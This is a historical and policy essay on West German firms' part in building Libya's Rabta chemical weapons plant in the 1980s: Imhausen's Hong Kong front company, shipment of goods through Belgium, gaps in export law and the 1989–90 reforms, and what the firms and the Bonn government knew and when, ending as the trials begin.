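# Imhausen-Chemie and Libya's Rabta chemical weapons plant: company responsibility, export-control gaps and the comparison with AI

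## What was built at Rabta, and how was the German role hidden?

In the 1980s, Libya under Muammar Gaddafi built a chemical weapons factory at Rabta, in the desert about 75 miles southwest of Tripoli, and presented it as a pharmaceutical plant. Its main foreign partner was Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in Lahr, in south-western West Germany. Companies from about a dozen countries contributed, and several later said they had believed they were supplying something else. The United States publicised the plant in the autumn of 1988. The dispute that followed between the US and West German governments is unusually well documented.

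*Libya Chemical Facilities*, a set of site profiles by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, describes the complex as a plant for making chemical agents, a store for chemical munitions and a steel mill, defended by Soviet-made surface-to-air missiles. The metalworking is hard to explain as part of a pharmaceutical project. In February 1989 the West German government told parliament that its foreign intelligence service, the BND, had concluded from the construction drawings that the metal workshop would make hollow bodies, presumably shells and bombs (Bundesregierung 1989).

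Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen ran Imhausen-Chemie. His group included the Gesellschaft für Automation (GfA), an automation firm in Bochum, and had offices in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. The company knew how to design chemical plants and needed money. Zanders and Remacle (1991), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, the proceedings of a Brussels conference on the affair, describe it as struggling to survive when it signed contracts for the project.

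Libya was interested in chemical weapons several years before the German contract. In February 1981 the BND reported that Libya meant to acquire agents it could deliver by artillery, helicopter, aircraft and missile, and planned to buy the necessary chemicals in Western Europe. Its motives are less certain. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990), a background study for the same conference, cites a general view among Arab governments that chemical weapons could offset Israel's nuclear monopoly in the region. Libya was also fighting a war in Chad, and Chad's government accused it of using gas there, though no independent source confirmed this. In October 1987 German businessmen told their embassy in Tripoli that the Libyan military knew it was on the defensive and was hoping for a miracle weapon, probably gas. Libya's government denied any intention of making chemical weapons.

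Building such a plant broke no general treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, and only between states that had joined it. Making and storing them stayed lawful until the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed from 1993 onwards. West Germany had made a binding promise not to manufacture them, but that promise did not apply to Libya. The Bundesregierung's *Zum Problem einer Proliferation von chemischen Massenvernichtungsmitteln durch Firmen aus der Bundesrepublik* (1990), its answer to a parliamentary question from the Greens, reports that Bonn looked into demanding the German equipment back but had no claim, because on the evidence available Libya had violated no duty in international law towards West Germany. The only legal way to stop the project was therefore to stop the suppliers through export licensing.

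### Why a weapons plant can pass for a drug factory

Even without deceit, licensing officers would have faced a difficulty, because a chemical weapons plant consists largely of dual-use goods, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Pumps, reaction vessels, corrosion-resistant pipes and electronic process controls are also used to make drugs, dyes and pesticides. GfA's control system for the project, for example, was a Siemens Teleperm M, which the German government described as a universal device for civilian purposes that was not designed for weapons.

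The same holds for many precursors, the chemicals from which a chemical weapon agent can be made. Imhausen produced none of those on the international watch lists, so they had to come from elsewhere, and a buyer could usually name an ordinary purpose for them. In 1983 the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum sold Iraq 500 tons of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that is also used in dyes. Iraq said it wanted the chemical for agriculture. A company vice-president later told Belgian members of parliament that orders of 500 to 3,000 tons of sulphur compounds were not uncommon in that trade, while an American pesticide researcher doubted that farming used thiodiglycol at all. When specialists disagreed this much, a customs officer had little chance of judging such a claim. According to Zanders, a Belgian minister answering an enquiry about the shipment wrongly said that "T.D.G." stood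 for tertiary diglycol, which was not on the control list and so needed no licence.

Single pieces of equipment were weak evidence for the same reason. In July 1985 the German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen's customer wanted glass pipes instead of steel ones, which the source took as a sign of poison gas. The BND replied that glass pipes indicated nothing of the kind, and it may well have been right about the pipes. A combination of features later persuaded the service. The drawings it examined in January 1989 showed airtight windows and doors, gas-tight walls between the production area and the control room, specially lined pipes and a flare for burning off waste gas, all in a plant far too large for the two pharmaceutical products it was supposed to make. The metalworking shop belonged to the same overall plan, and someone had left the spaces for the firms' names blank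 on the chemical plant's drawings.

### A contract with two addresses

The deal dates from 1984. At his trial in 1990, Hippenstiel-Imhausen said that Ihsan Barbouti had approached him in mid-1984 about a "multi-purpose" chemical plant under the project name Pharma 150. TIME put the value of the contract, supposedly for pharmaceuticals and insecticides, at $150 million and Hippenstiel-Imhausen's profit at $12 million.

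Barbouti was an Iraqi-born engineer based in London who, according to NTI, advised Gaddafi. His company, Ihsan Barbouti International (IBI), was the intermediary between Libya and the European suppliers. It had branches in most industrial countries, many of them only letterboxes, and American officials believed that its Frankfurt office existed solely to manage the construction of Rabta. Business papers that customs investigators obtained in the winter of 1988–89 show that IBI handled the money and the purchasing, down to small parts, while Imhausen and its branches had a major share in planning at least the chemical side, which comprised 30 buildings.

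Imhausen's work for a Libyan agent would have attracted attention, so the project had a different customer on paper, the Pen-Tsao-Materia-Medica-Center, which had offices in Hong Kong and Hamburg. Pen-Tsao was a front company, a firm that conceals the real buyer, seller or destination. When German auditors examined Imhausen's books in January 1989, they found a November 1984 contract under which Imhausen sold Pen-Tsao the know-how for a multi-purpose plant for fine chemicals and pharmaceutical ingredients. The price was 32.4 million Deutschmarks, and Pen-Tsao had paid most of it. The auditors found no sign in the books that the plans had gone further than Hong Kong.

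In selling to Pen-Tsao, Imhausen was more or less selling to itself. Pen-Tsao shared its Hong Kong office with Dee Trading, Imhausen's largest shareholder, which held 23 per cent of the company. The BND also noted that Imhausen and Pen-Tsao had staff in common.

Zanders and Remacle report that, in addition to the cover on paper, Imhausen built a factory in Hong Kong, on the Yuen Long industrial estate, and gave it the same name as the Libyan one, Pharma 150. A supplier with an order for "Pharma 150, Hong Kong" could look up the address and find a building there, and an invoice or drawing with the project's name on it fitted either site. Many firms named Hong Kong as the destination of their goods. Siemens apparently believed its control system was going there. Alfred Teves, a German subsidiary of the American company ITT, said its cooling equipment was too, and the Frankfurt company John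 Zink had exported a waste-gas incinerator to Hong Kong on an order from IBI.

The Libyan site was big enough to support several cover stories at once, each suited to what the supplier sold, and some orders did not need the Hong Kong story. Barbouti placed large orders for general construction work with German building companies between 1985 and 1987, and their representatives thought they were supplying a metal works. Japan Steel Works delivered machine tools for what it took to be a desalination plant.

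Salzgitter Industriebau was the most awkward participant for the government in Bonn because it was part of a state-owned group. The BND reported in November 1988 that the plans for the plant had come from Salzgitter. The company at first denied drawing them up, but admitted delivering pipes and electrical equipment between 1984 and 1987 for a pharmaceutical unit, which Imhausen had ordered for a subsidiary in Hong Kong. It later emerged that the two firms had held several meetings about the construction in Libya.

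The published accounts disagree about when all this began, and most of the disagreements can be settled.

| Event | Dates given | Most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Imhausen's agreement with IBI | September 1984 (NTI); 1986 (Zanders and Remacle) | 1984, with further contracts in 1986 |
| Founding of Pen-Tsao | 1 April 1987 (Zanders and Remacle); party to a contract in November 1984 (Bundesregierung) | By November 1984 |
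| Salzgitter's engagement | 1989 (NTI); deliveries from 1984 (Zanders and Remacle) | 1984 or, at the latest, early 1985 |

The earlier date for Pen-Tsao rests on Imhausen's own books, an imperfect source because the BND had heard that the firm's staff carried documents abroad in the spring of 1988. But the Moscow tip of July 1985, which came from outside the company, already mentioned a contract that Imhausen had concluded in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project. The 1987 date may belong to a later registration, perhaps of the Hamburg office. The same tip mentioned a German state-owned group as a participant, which fits Salzgitter and rules out NTI's contract date of 1989. NTI took that date from a German radio report of 16 January 1989 and probably gave the year of the broadcast instead of the year of the contract.

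### From Hamburg to Tripoli by way of Antwerp

The goods were sent to Libya through a third country, a practice called transshipment, in this case to hide their destination. Belgium suited this purpose because it did not then require authorisation for strategic chemicals in transit, and its customs service physically checked no more than 2 per cent of shipments. Transit papers could even give the destination as "sea", a term oil traders used for cargoes likely to change owners during the voyage.

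Press reports compiled by Zanders and Remacle trace most of one consignment's route. In early 1986 Imhausen and IBI used Cross Link, an Antwerp trading company owned by Jozef Gedopt, to send building materials and chemicals to Libya. Cross Link, like its customers, had financial difficulties. The Wilhelm Schulte left Hamburg that February with Hong Kong declared as her final destination, which would have raised few questions about a firm with a real building project there. She then picked up the chemicals in Antwerp. Gedopt allegedly falsified the freight documents at Barbouti's request, and the cargo went to Tripoli.

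Gedopt could not obtain the export licences that some shipments required, so an associate, August Vleminckx, organised them through another company, Sanexomar, without its knowledge. Gedopt seems to have handled goods for Rabta as early as 1985 and also used the ports of Zeebrugge, Rotterdam and Le Havre. Belgian police arrested him on 11 January 1989.

The BND gave a slightly different version, in which a Belgian forwarder took Imhausen's cargo and someone changed the declarations on the high seas. German customs investigators tried to confirm that the declarations were changed at sea but could not. They did obtain IBI's freight papers, which listed Tripoli as the port of arrival but seldom listed what was in the containers. The papers included a telex from Gedopt's firm about a delivery of thiodiglycol from Hong Kong to Libya. Some goods apparently did go through Hong Kong, and not just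 on paper, which agrees with NTI's statement that German equipment reached Libya through Hong Kong and Singapore. The exact paperwork for any one voyage remains uncertain, but the freight papers leave little doubt that Libya was the real destination.

### What the plant produced

Rabta did not begin production as early as intelligence services had forecast. In June 1987 the BND passed on an allied service's estimate of one to three tons of the nerve agent sarin a day, and soon afterwards it expected production to begin that September. An accident damaged the plant in August 1988, and in January 1989 German and American experts meeting in Washington agreed that production had still not started and that Libya could not repair the damage or finish the plant by itself.

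By March 1990 the US and German governments both believed that Libya had made about 30 tons of mustard gas, but they disagreed about what this meant. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the plant was ready for full-scale production of mustard gas and nerve agents, and reported enough containers for 150 bombs, with five more arriving each day. The BND rejected the idea that Libya could make nerve agents there. According to Zanders, it believed the Libyans had produced the mustard gas by makeshift methods that badly corroded unsuitable equipment. The German view fits the output better. Reports from the early 1990s put Rabta's capacity at 10,000 pounds of agent a day (about 4.5 metric tons), and at that rate the plant would have made 30 tons in about a week.

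Libya continued to claim that the plant made medicines. Its ambassador to the United Nations offered to open it to UN inspectors, but he could not name a single medicine it made when a former American official challenged him on television. On 14 March 1990, a week after the new American accusations, Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the plant. American and French satellite photographs showed very little damage. Lorries had reportedly left the site in convoy just beforehand, and the workers had reportedly received an unexpected holiday. Most observers concluded that Libya had staged the fire, and an Italian official called it "a self-provoked accident to ward off the threat of another American attack", referring to the air raids of 1986.

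Exposure hampered work at Rabta but did not end the programme. Libya built a near copy of the plant at Sebha in the south, for which Imhausen reportedly supplied plans, and then began an underground complex near Tarhunah. In October 1995 Gaddafi held a ceremony at Rabta to open a pharmaceutical plant, a joint venture with an Egyptian company, so the cover story had become at least partly true. Western governments had rejected earlier claims that Rabta had been converted, and some evidence suggests that weapons production resumed there in September 1996, though probably in small quantities.

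Libya renounced its chemical weapons in December 2003 and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early the next year. In March 2004 it declared more than 20 metric tons of mustard gas to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate. That is close to the 1990 estimate and far below the 100 tons some reports alleged in the mid-1990s. Libya also disclosed that it had closed one of its weapons plants, but did not say publicly which one. It gave the inspectors a plan for destroying its production facilities. NTI's account of Rabta ends there and does not say what happened to the buildings.

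## Which parts of the project did export law miss, and did the reforms close the gaps?

Much of what German firms did for Rabta was legal at the time, though some of it probably was not. The two are easy to confuse because the same cover story hid both. Under West Germany's Foreign Trade Act (AWG) of 1961, exports were unrestricted in principle, and the government was required to interfere with them as little as possible. Exporters needed a licence only for items on an official list, an arrangement known as list-based control.

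### The rule Imhausen ignored

The German export list was already strict on chemical plants. Until 1984 it covered only equipment "specially constructed" for making poison agents, which no ordinary pesticide factory would fit. After reports linked German companies to Iraq's poison gas production, the government rewrote the entry. From 9 August 1984 exporters needed a licence for plants, parts of plants and equipment "suitable" for making mustard gas, organophosphorus compounds (the family that includes nerve agents and many pesticides) or other highly toxic compounds. In its February 1989 report to parliament, the federal government said that no other state controlled chemical plants in this way. American exporters could ship a chemical plant without an individual licence, apart from a few components such as certain electronic process controls.

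The 1984 rule exempted deliveries to members of the OECD, the organisation of industrialised countries, and contracts worth up to 30,000 Deutschmarks. Hong Kong was not a member, so naming it as the destination did not exempt listed equipment from licensing, although it made the customer look harmless. Imhausen had filed no licence application since 1982, whether for Libya or Hong Kong.

This made the government's extra precautions useless, because they covered only exporters who applied for a licence. From November 1984 the licensing authority, the Federal Economics Office in Eschborn, had to refer every application to export chemical plant to Libya to the government. From January 1986 it had to refer applications for all other exports to Libya as well.

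It was also difficult to judge whether equipment was "suitable" for making chemical weapons. In 1984, the West German government described the plants delivered to Iraq as catalogue equipment unsuited to that purpose. By December 1988, experts in the criminal case thought that prosecutors could very probably prove the opposite. The Bundesregierung's *Zum Problem einer Proliferation von chemischen Massenvernichtungsmitteln* (1990) explains that each answer reflected what the government knew at the time. That is reasonable, but a licensing officer has to decide without waiting four years for better evidence.

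It was not clear whether the plant's control unit needed an export licence. According to the February 1989 report, Imhausen or an associated firm had sent a control unit to Hong Kong but could have sent it to Libya without a licence. A year later, prosecutors in Mannheim were examining whether the unlicensed export of a Teleperm M control system had broken the 1984 rule. Neither document identifies the two devices as the same one, but they very probably were, since both were electronic control units from the Imhausen group with Hong Kong as the stated destination.

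The two legal assessments can also both be right. The standard system needed no licence, and the Economics Office had given the manufacturer a certificate confirming this. The certificate was valid for every country, so the manufacturer did not have to name one. It did not cover a system with special programming to run licensable equipment, because that programming made the control system itself licensable. A customer could buy the certified hardware first and have the special programming done later.

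### What needed no licence at all

The largest gap in export law was its coverage of know-how. The sale of plans to Pen-Tsao, the only relevant export that the auditors found in Imhausen's books, was legal. German law restricted technical documents and unpublished knowledge only if the recipient was in the Eastern bloc, and the 1984 rule on chemical plants covered goods but not the drawings for making them. Imhausen could have posted the same plans directly to Tripoli without breaking export law, so the Hong Kong contract protected it more from attention than from prosecution.

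Technical assistance, meaning help through knowledge, training or work on site, was also unrestricted. The government presumed that Imhausen had sent engineers to Libya, but neither manual work nor expert advice on a chemical weapons plant abroad was a crime. Germany's War Weapons Control Act (KWKG) applied almost entirely to acts inside the country, and Zanders points out that it covered finished weapons but not their components or the knowledge behind them. In November 1988, officials drafting talking points for the foreign minister's visit to Washington advised him that even if Germans were working at the Libyan plant, Bonn could not legally act against that alone.

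A third gap was brokering. If a company in West Germany bought sensitive goods in one foreign country and sold them in another, and the goods never entered Germany, it needed a licence only for sales to the Eastern bloc, South Africa or Namibia. This was convenient for a purchasing office like IBI's in Frankfurt.

Export law also missed goods that no control list would sensibly include. In papers they secured in December 1988, customs investigators found orders for wall modules, windows and other building materials, none of which needed a licence. Controls covered only some precursors. The Australia Group, an informal group of states that has coordinated controls on chemical weapon inputs since 1985, had agreed on compulsory licensing for eight precursors and left another 32 to voluntary checks by the chemical industry.

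Even for listed goods, exporting without a licence was a crime only if prosecutors could show that it had actually harmed West Germany's security or the peaceful coexistence of nations, or had considerably harmed the country's foreign relations. Otherwise it was a regulatory offence with a fine of up to 500,000 marks, a small sum beside a contract worth 32.4 million.

### The Belgian side

Belgium began requiring licences for exports of five precursors in June 1984 and added three more in January 1987, but these orders did not cover chemicals passing through Belgium in transit. The export rule was also easy to evade, because the same compound often trades under several names and the 1984 order identified chemicals by name and a Belgian statistical number, without the registry number that chemists use internationally.

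The penalties were weak as well. Breaking an embargo was not in itself an offence, so prosecutors had to find another charge, such as forgery. Exporting without a licence was a customs offence that carried four months to a year in prison, whereas an economic offence could have brought five years. According to Zanders, the licensing service could not refuse an applicant on the grounds of a conviction for arms trafficking. The simplified country list that Belgian suppliers used put Hong Kong in the same group as Sweden and Switzerland.

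### Too few people, and no data

Better rules would not have achieved much with the staff available. About 80 people in Eschborn handled some 80,000 licence applications a year, roughly a thousand each, and few of them had the technical training to judge a chemical plant. West Germany's customs service had 1,930 officers to monitor around 15 million export shipments a year, or about 7,800 per officer.

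Customs could also inspect a company's books afterwards. Its 105 auditors carried out about 1,500 foreign trade audits a year, two-thirds of them on exports. As a rule, they checked a company's compliance with export restrictions only if something prompted them to.

The authorities lacked data as well as people. Exporters had to declare their name, the type of goods and the destination, but these declarations went to the Federal Statistical Office, which could not share them because of statistical secrecy. Nobody in the licensing office or the customs investigation service could look up what German firms had shipped to Libya, or what a small company in Lahr had shipped to Hong Kong. France, Britain and the United States already had comprehensive systems for this. In 1989 the German government conceded that it could probably have acted earlier if it had connected its information better.

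### The repairs of 1989 and 1990

The government changed what it could by order, which was quick, and sent the rest to parliament, which was not.

| Gap in 1988 | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and know-how for chemical plants free outside the Eastern bloc | Licence for all countries outside the OECD | April 1989 |
| Brokering between foreign countries mostly free | Licence for listed goods going outside the OECD | April 1989 |
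| Standard control system free worldwide | Licence for deliveries to Rabta | April 1989 |
| Eight precursors under licence | Fifty under licence | By March 1990 |
| No Belgian licence for chemicals in transit | Licence for nine precursors | December 1989 |
| Export crime required proof of actual harm | Likely danger enough | 1990 |
| Helping with chemical weapons abroad no crime | Two to 15 years in prison | November 1990 |

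The last of these was the most important and took the longest. The cabinet approved an outline in February 1989, but the government missed its own deadline of 1 January 1990. Zanders attributes this to delaying tactics by the governing Christian Democrats, and reports that the US government responded by refusing to relax certain restrictions on technology exports to the Eastern bloc. The Bundestag held its final debate on 1 June 1990 and expected the law to take effect a month later, but the law was dated 5 November.

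It added a ban to the KWKG on developing, making or trading in chemical weapons, and on "promoting" any of these, a verb the government had chosen for its breadth. The ban applied to Germans abroad even where local law allowed the work, and it also covered supplying a weapons plant from Germany. Prosecutors no longer had to show any effect on foreign relations. Under this law, the engineers at Rabta and anyone who knowingly sold the plans would have been committing a serious crime.

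The parties disagreed about how much the coalition had weakened the package. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 11/215* (1990), the transcript of the June debate, the Social Democrat Albrecht Müller objected that the minimum sentence for nuclear weapons offences had fallen from two years to one, which made probation possible again. He also attacked a new condition that reckless help was punishable only if it was "not insignificant". He argued that several suppliers could together make a large contribution and all go free because each one's share was small. The governing parties rejected this reading. Müller was talking about the nuclear offence, but his description of suppliers each making a small contribution matched fairly exactly how Rabta's suppliers had worked.

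The opposition Social Democrats returned to the subject in February 1991, during the Gulf War, when German supplies to Iraq's arms industry were embarrassing Bonn again. Their bill, the SPD-Fraktion's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einschränkung von Rüstungsexporten* (1991), accepted the new chemical weapons offence and concentrated on the AWG, under which unlicensed exports were still crimes only if they were likely to endanger security, peace or foreign relations. Prosecutors tended to wait for the Foreign Office's opinion on this and had apparently always followed it. In effect, the government decided whether an illegal export was a crime or punishable only by a fine, and it had an interest in playing down cases that its own controls had missed. The bill proposed to drop the condition for arms-related goods, make audits compulsory when there was evidence of an offence, and let the authorities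 refuse licences to companies whose managers were under suspicion.

Belgium's reforms were narrower. Its two orders of 29 November 1989 required licences for the export and transit of nine precursors, identified by the customs codes used across the European Community. The orders exempted cargo that stayed on the same ship or lorry. Zanders thought they dealt with the largest deficiencies but would not deter a company determined to break the law.

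### From lists to end uses

The April 1989 entry for Rabta worked on a different principle from the rest of the list, because it restricted exports by their use rather than by the type of item. A control system that any firm could send elsewhere in the world without a licence now needed one if it was going to that site in the Libyan desert.

In the early 1990s Germany turned this principle into a general catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or has been told by the authorities, that they are meant for a forbidden end use. Germany also extended licensing to technical assistance. The June 1990 legislation had been a step towards this by allowing the government to regulate the work of German technicians on foreign missile projects.

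The United States took the same step at almost the same time. President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, and regulations that followed in 1991 required a licence for any item that an exporter knew was going to a chemical, biological or missile programme. Libya was part of the reason. Concern about chemical and biological weapons predated the Gulf crisis, since the Senate had passed a bill against their spread on 17 May 1990, more than two months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. But Iraq was probably the more immediate cause, because American troops were already facing an army that had used gas when the administration acted.

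International rules followed more slowly. The European Community agreed to require licences for eight precursors in February 1989, five years after the Commission first proposed a regulation on them. A common European catch-all control applied only from 1995. The Australia Group extended its lists to chemical production equipment in the early 1990s, as Bonn had been urging since April 1988, and adopted a catch-all rule in 2002.

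A catch-all control would have made a difference against Imhausen, which knew who the real customer was and would have needed a licence for everything it sent to Rabta, even the window frames. But other suppliers believed the Hong Kong factory was real. The rule would have applied to them only if the authorities had known of the forbidden use and told them about it.

### Costs, and a later test

German industry's main objection was that controls by one country alone would not work. Its three leading associations raised it in January 1989, though they supported the controls. In the June 1990 debate, the Christian Democrat Peter Kittelmann pointed out that Britain and Switzerland restricted neither their citizens' work on weapons projects abroad nor the transfer of technical plans. A Swiss engineering firm could therefore legally sell what a German competitor could not, and Libya had already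 bought from about a dozen countries.

The competitive damage is harder to establish. From August 1984 to February 1990 the Economics Office licensed exports of chemical plant worth 239 million marks, about 43 million a year, while West Germany's annual trade surplus exceeded 70 billion marks. That suggests a small burden, though the figure leaves out orders that firms lost or never pursued. Firms did face delays, and the government itself called the waiting times for licences unacceptable.

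Industry did win one important concession. The new rules on know-how and brokering exempted the OECD countries, as the 1984 rule had, because checking the constant exchange between German parent companies and their foreign subsidiaries would have taken too much work. The exemption assumed that the other OECD members would control what left their own territory, but Belgium had just shown that they did not always do so.

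In the 1990s German parts for Libya's underground site near Tarhuna again travelled through Belgium. The exemption covered only goods that were really staying in an OECD country, so it did not protect these deliveries, but a declaration naming a Belgian customer would have raised few questions at a German customs office. The reforms had closed most of the legal gaps. In the 1980s a supplier could give Libya a good deal of help without breaking German law, but after November 1990 anyone who knowingly equipped Tarhuna from Germany was committing a crime. Evasion remained possible because customs checks still depended on what officers could see on a form.

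## What did the firms and the government know, and who was held responsible?

The many people who worked on Rabta knew anywhere from almost nothing to nearly everything about the plant. What each person knew matters a great deal in judging how much blame they deserve, but it made little difference to export licensing before 1990, which depended mainly on what an exporter shipped.

### From the organiser to the outer suppliers

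Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen knew the most. He resigned in March 1989, saying he hoped this would help clear up the affair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Tied to Libya Held*. When police arrested him that May, he denied any part in the plant. TIME reported that at his trial a year later he admitted he had realised soon after accepting the contract in 1984 that it was for nerve gas. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, reported instead that he pleaded guilty to breaking export law but maintained that the plant was for pharmaceuticals. TIME is probably right, because it was reporting on the end of the trial, while the agency was summarising the case more than a year later. He would also have had little reason to use a second plant in Hong Kong to hide the Libyan one if he had believed it was for pharmaceuticals.

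Eugen Lang, Imhausen's chief chemist, first said he had known nothing about poison gas until the American media reported it in 1989. In court in 1991 he confessed that he had known since 1986. He produced a cheque for 225,000 marks, which he called his bonus from the project, and said he had sent a similar sum to the tax authorities. The BND dated the first construction it observed at Rabta to 1986, so by his own account Lang knew the plant's purpose when much of the work was still to be done. His colleague Rüdiger Berndt, who helped design the plant, continued to deny that he had known early on and said he had believed it was a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. Even someone inside Imhausen could have believed this, because the company's own contract named a Hong Kong customer.

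Salzgitter is the hardest case to judge. In January 1989 the finance ministry asked the state-owned group to explain itself, and over two weeks its answers became more damaging. Salzgitter first said that it had no connection with Libya, and that its subsidiary had planned pipework and electrical systems for an Imhausen plant in Hong Kong between 1984 and early 1987, for about 8 million marks. On 20 January it reported that its internal auditors had found no mention of Libya in the files. Late in the evening of 29 January, the chairman telephoned the ministry to say that the company had found a letter from Imhausen dated 25 February 1985. An attached telex contained the word "rabta", or possibly "rasta". Salzgitter's engineers had meanwhile inspected the factory in Hong Kong, and it did not match the plans their company had supplied.

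The company said, in an explanation the federal government passed on to parliament, that the five employees on the project had either read past the word "Rabta" or taken it for the name of an electrical substation. This is believable as far as the word itself goes, because the BND did not mention Rabta until June 1987, and a pipework engineer had no reason to recognise the name two years earlier.

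Other evidence is harder to explain away. According to the tip that reached the Moscow embassy in July 1985, specialists on the project doubted it was meant for Hong Kong, and someone had mentioned Libya as the real destination. The embassy did not say which company these specialists worked for, but somebody on the project had guessed correctly within five months of the telex. The press also reported meetings between Salzgitter and Imhausen about construction in Libya. In a speech to the US Senate, *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), the Republican senator Jesse Helms claimed that Salzgitter had assigned 45 engineers to design the plant and that this was an open secret, but he gave no source for either claim.

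Suppliers less directly involved in the project knew less about it. Toshiba provided an electrical power station and said it believed Libya was building a desalination plant. Teves thought its cooling equipment was for Hong Kong, so it was wrong about the country as well as the purpose. The evidence for their ignorance is mostly their own word, which Zanders collected from press reports. But the goods didn't reveal the plant's purpose, since a desalination plant needs electricity as much as a nerve gas plant does. In November 1988 the BND also doubted whether two large suppliers, which the government's report does not name, had known the end use.

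Such companies would probably have seen only one warning sign in an order from Imhausen for Hong Kong, which was that they knew little about the end user. In January 1989 Germany's three leading business associations listed this as a reason for exporters of dual-use goods to be careful, along with an unfamiliar customer and unclear transport routes or destinations. But Imhausen was an established German company, and there really was a factory in Hong Kong.

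The Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum also believed its customer at first. When it sold thiodiglycol to Iraq in 1983, it had seen papers giving Baghdad as the destination, but there were no reports yet of chemical attacks and the sale needed no licence. In 1984, once it knew that Iraq was using mustard gas, it stopped all further deliveries, before Belgian controls required it to.

In 1985 Phillips shipped another five tons to Spain without the licence it by then needed, which it obtained only six months later. The Belgian newspaper that uncovered the sales believed that this chemical had also gone to Iraq. Phillips said the Spanish buyer wanted it for dyes, and both companies said the consignment had been destroyed because it did not meet the buyer's specifications. Still, Phillips gave up a customer because of what it had learned about him, while Lang, who knew much more about his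 own customer, kept the bonus until his trial.

### The warnings that reached Bonn

In February 1989 the government published a list of the warnings it had received, including the contents of previously secret BND reports. The following entries are the most relevant to Rabta and Imhausen.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 1985 | Moscow embassy cable names Imhausen and mentions Libya as the suspected destination | Economics Office finds no licence applications; BND has no information of its own |
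| 22 June 1987 | BND passes on an allied report that a poison gas factory near Rabta is almost finished | BND confirms the site from satellite pictures in August |
| 26 January 1988 | Tripoli embassy reports a claim that German firms are involved, without names | Foreign ministry forwards it to the BND, which writes the same day that no West German firm is known to have taken part |
| 18 May 1988 | US note names Imhausen as a supplier of a probable chemical weapons plant | Finance ministry decides against an audit of Imhausen for the time being |
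| 15 July 1988 | Allied service names IBI, Pen-Tsao and Imhausen | Customs investigators begin a preliminary inquiry into Imhausen on 2 August |
| 20 October 1988 | Chancellor Helmut Kohl receives his first briefing on the plant and Imhausen | Kohl informs the cabinet in mid-November, after an American briefing in Washington |

The government argued that no information before 15 July 1988 had been concrete enough to justify a targeted inquiry. Earlier tips were vague, and some contradicted each other. The government also said the state should not expose a citizen or company to public condemnation on mere suspicion.

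The BND's earlier reports of Libyan chemical weapons plants were a reason for caution. In July 1983 it had reported a working mustard gas plant, probably at Abu Kammash, and in early 1986 it placed one at the Tajura nuclear research centre. It withdrew the first report in October 1988, a week before Kohl's briefing, and could never confirm the second. Zanders suggests that the mistaken 1983 report may have made Bonn hesitate over Rabta, though he calls this speculation. He adds that German officials had reason to doubt American accusations, because the United States had bombed Tripoli in 1986 and was plainly hostile to Gaddafi.

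Helms concluded from the same list that civil servants knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. He counted 24 BND reports, at least five German embassy reports and seven American diplomatic notes on Libyan chemical weapons activity since 1980. His best evidence was the American note of 18 May 1988. By the government's own account, Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher learned of it on 16 January 1989, almost eight months later. Helms said that nobody at the ministry had been censured for the delay.

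Some of Helms's details are wrong, in ways that make the government look worse. He dated the Moscow cable to July 1984. The report to the Bundestag gives 5 July 1985, which must be right, because Imhausen and Pen-Tsao signed their contract in November 1984 and Helms's chronology lists the cable after an entry for December 1984. He also quoted the BND's April 1980 report about West German experts helping Libya, but left out its view that the plant might be an ordinary chemical factory and that no German company was knowingly involved. Many of the 24 reports he counted concerned Libya's general intentions or the wrong sites. Before 15 July 1988, only the Moscow cable and the American note named Imhausen.

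Those two were reason enough to look at Imhausen's books. Each time, the Economics Office checked whether Imhausen had applied for an export licence, which could not expose a company that never applied. The government could also have ordered a customs audit, which under German rules did not require any suspicion of an offence. In May 1988 the foreign ministry suggested considering audits of the companies in the American note. The finance ministry ordered one for Intec, a Bavarian company accused of helping Libya to refuel aircraft in flight, but not for Imhausen, because the Americans had not specified the goods. The lack of concrete evidence is a poor explanation for not sending auditors, though it is a good one for not prosecuting anyone before July 1988.

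By 1988 an audit might have found little. Imhausen's staff had reportedly moved papers abroad that spring, and when auditors arrived in January 1989 they found no illegal exports. Auditors would have had a better chance of finding evidence in 1985, when the plant was still far from finished.

Several entries suggest inattention more than a cover-up. In October 1986 an allied service asked West Germany's domestic intelligence agency about IBI's Frankfurt office and mentioned that IBI had a contract for a microbiological research centre in Libya. The agency confirmed that the office existed, saw no link to terrorism, stored no data and told no other authority. In March 1988 customs investigators heard that IBI might be involved in illegal technology transfer, looked the company up in the commercial register and closed the file within days. That November the BND claimed it had not known from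 any source before the summer that German companies were involved, although it had commented on the Moscow cable in July 1985.

Helms did have a point about the climate in which officials worked. Michael Brzoska, an expert on arms transfers whom Zanders cites, found that companies caught illegally exporting weapons or technology had received only short probation terms. One court accepted that experience had led a defendant to think the government was not very intent on enforcing its controls. Officials therefore did not need an order to leave a vague tip uninvestigated.

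Three Green members of parliament, Beer, Lippelt and Dietert-Scheuer (1996), asked in *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen* whether the Salzgitter manager Andreas Böhm had been in contact with the BND while his company was exporting for Rabta. They were following up press reports, so their question is not evidence that there was contact. If there was, the BND may have known about Salzgitter's part years before it told anyone.

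### The trials

Prosecutors in Offenburg opened a formal investigation on 13 January 1989. Twelve days later investigators searched Imhausen, GfA and Pen-Tsao's Hamburg office, among other places, and took about 75 removal boxes of papers. In February the case passed to Mannheim, which had a specialist office for economic crime. Police arrested Hippenstiel-Imhausen on 10 May, and a court in Karlsruhe later refused to release him, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *West German Court Won't Free Man Said to Have Aided Libya*.

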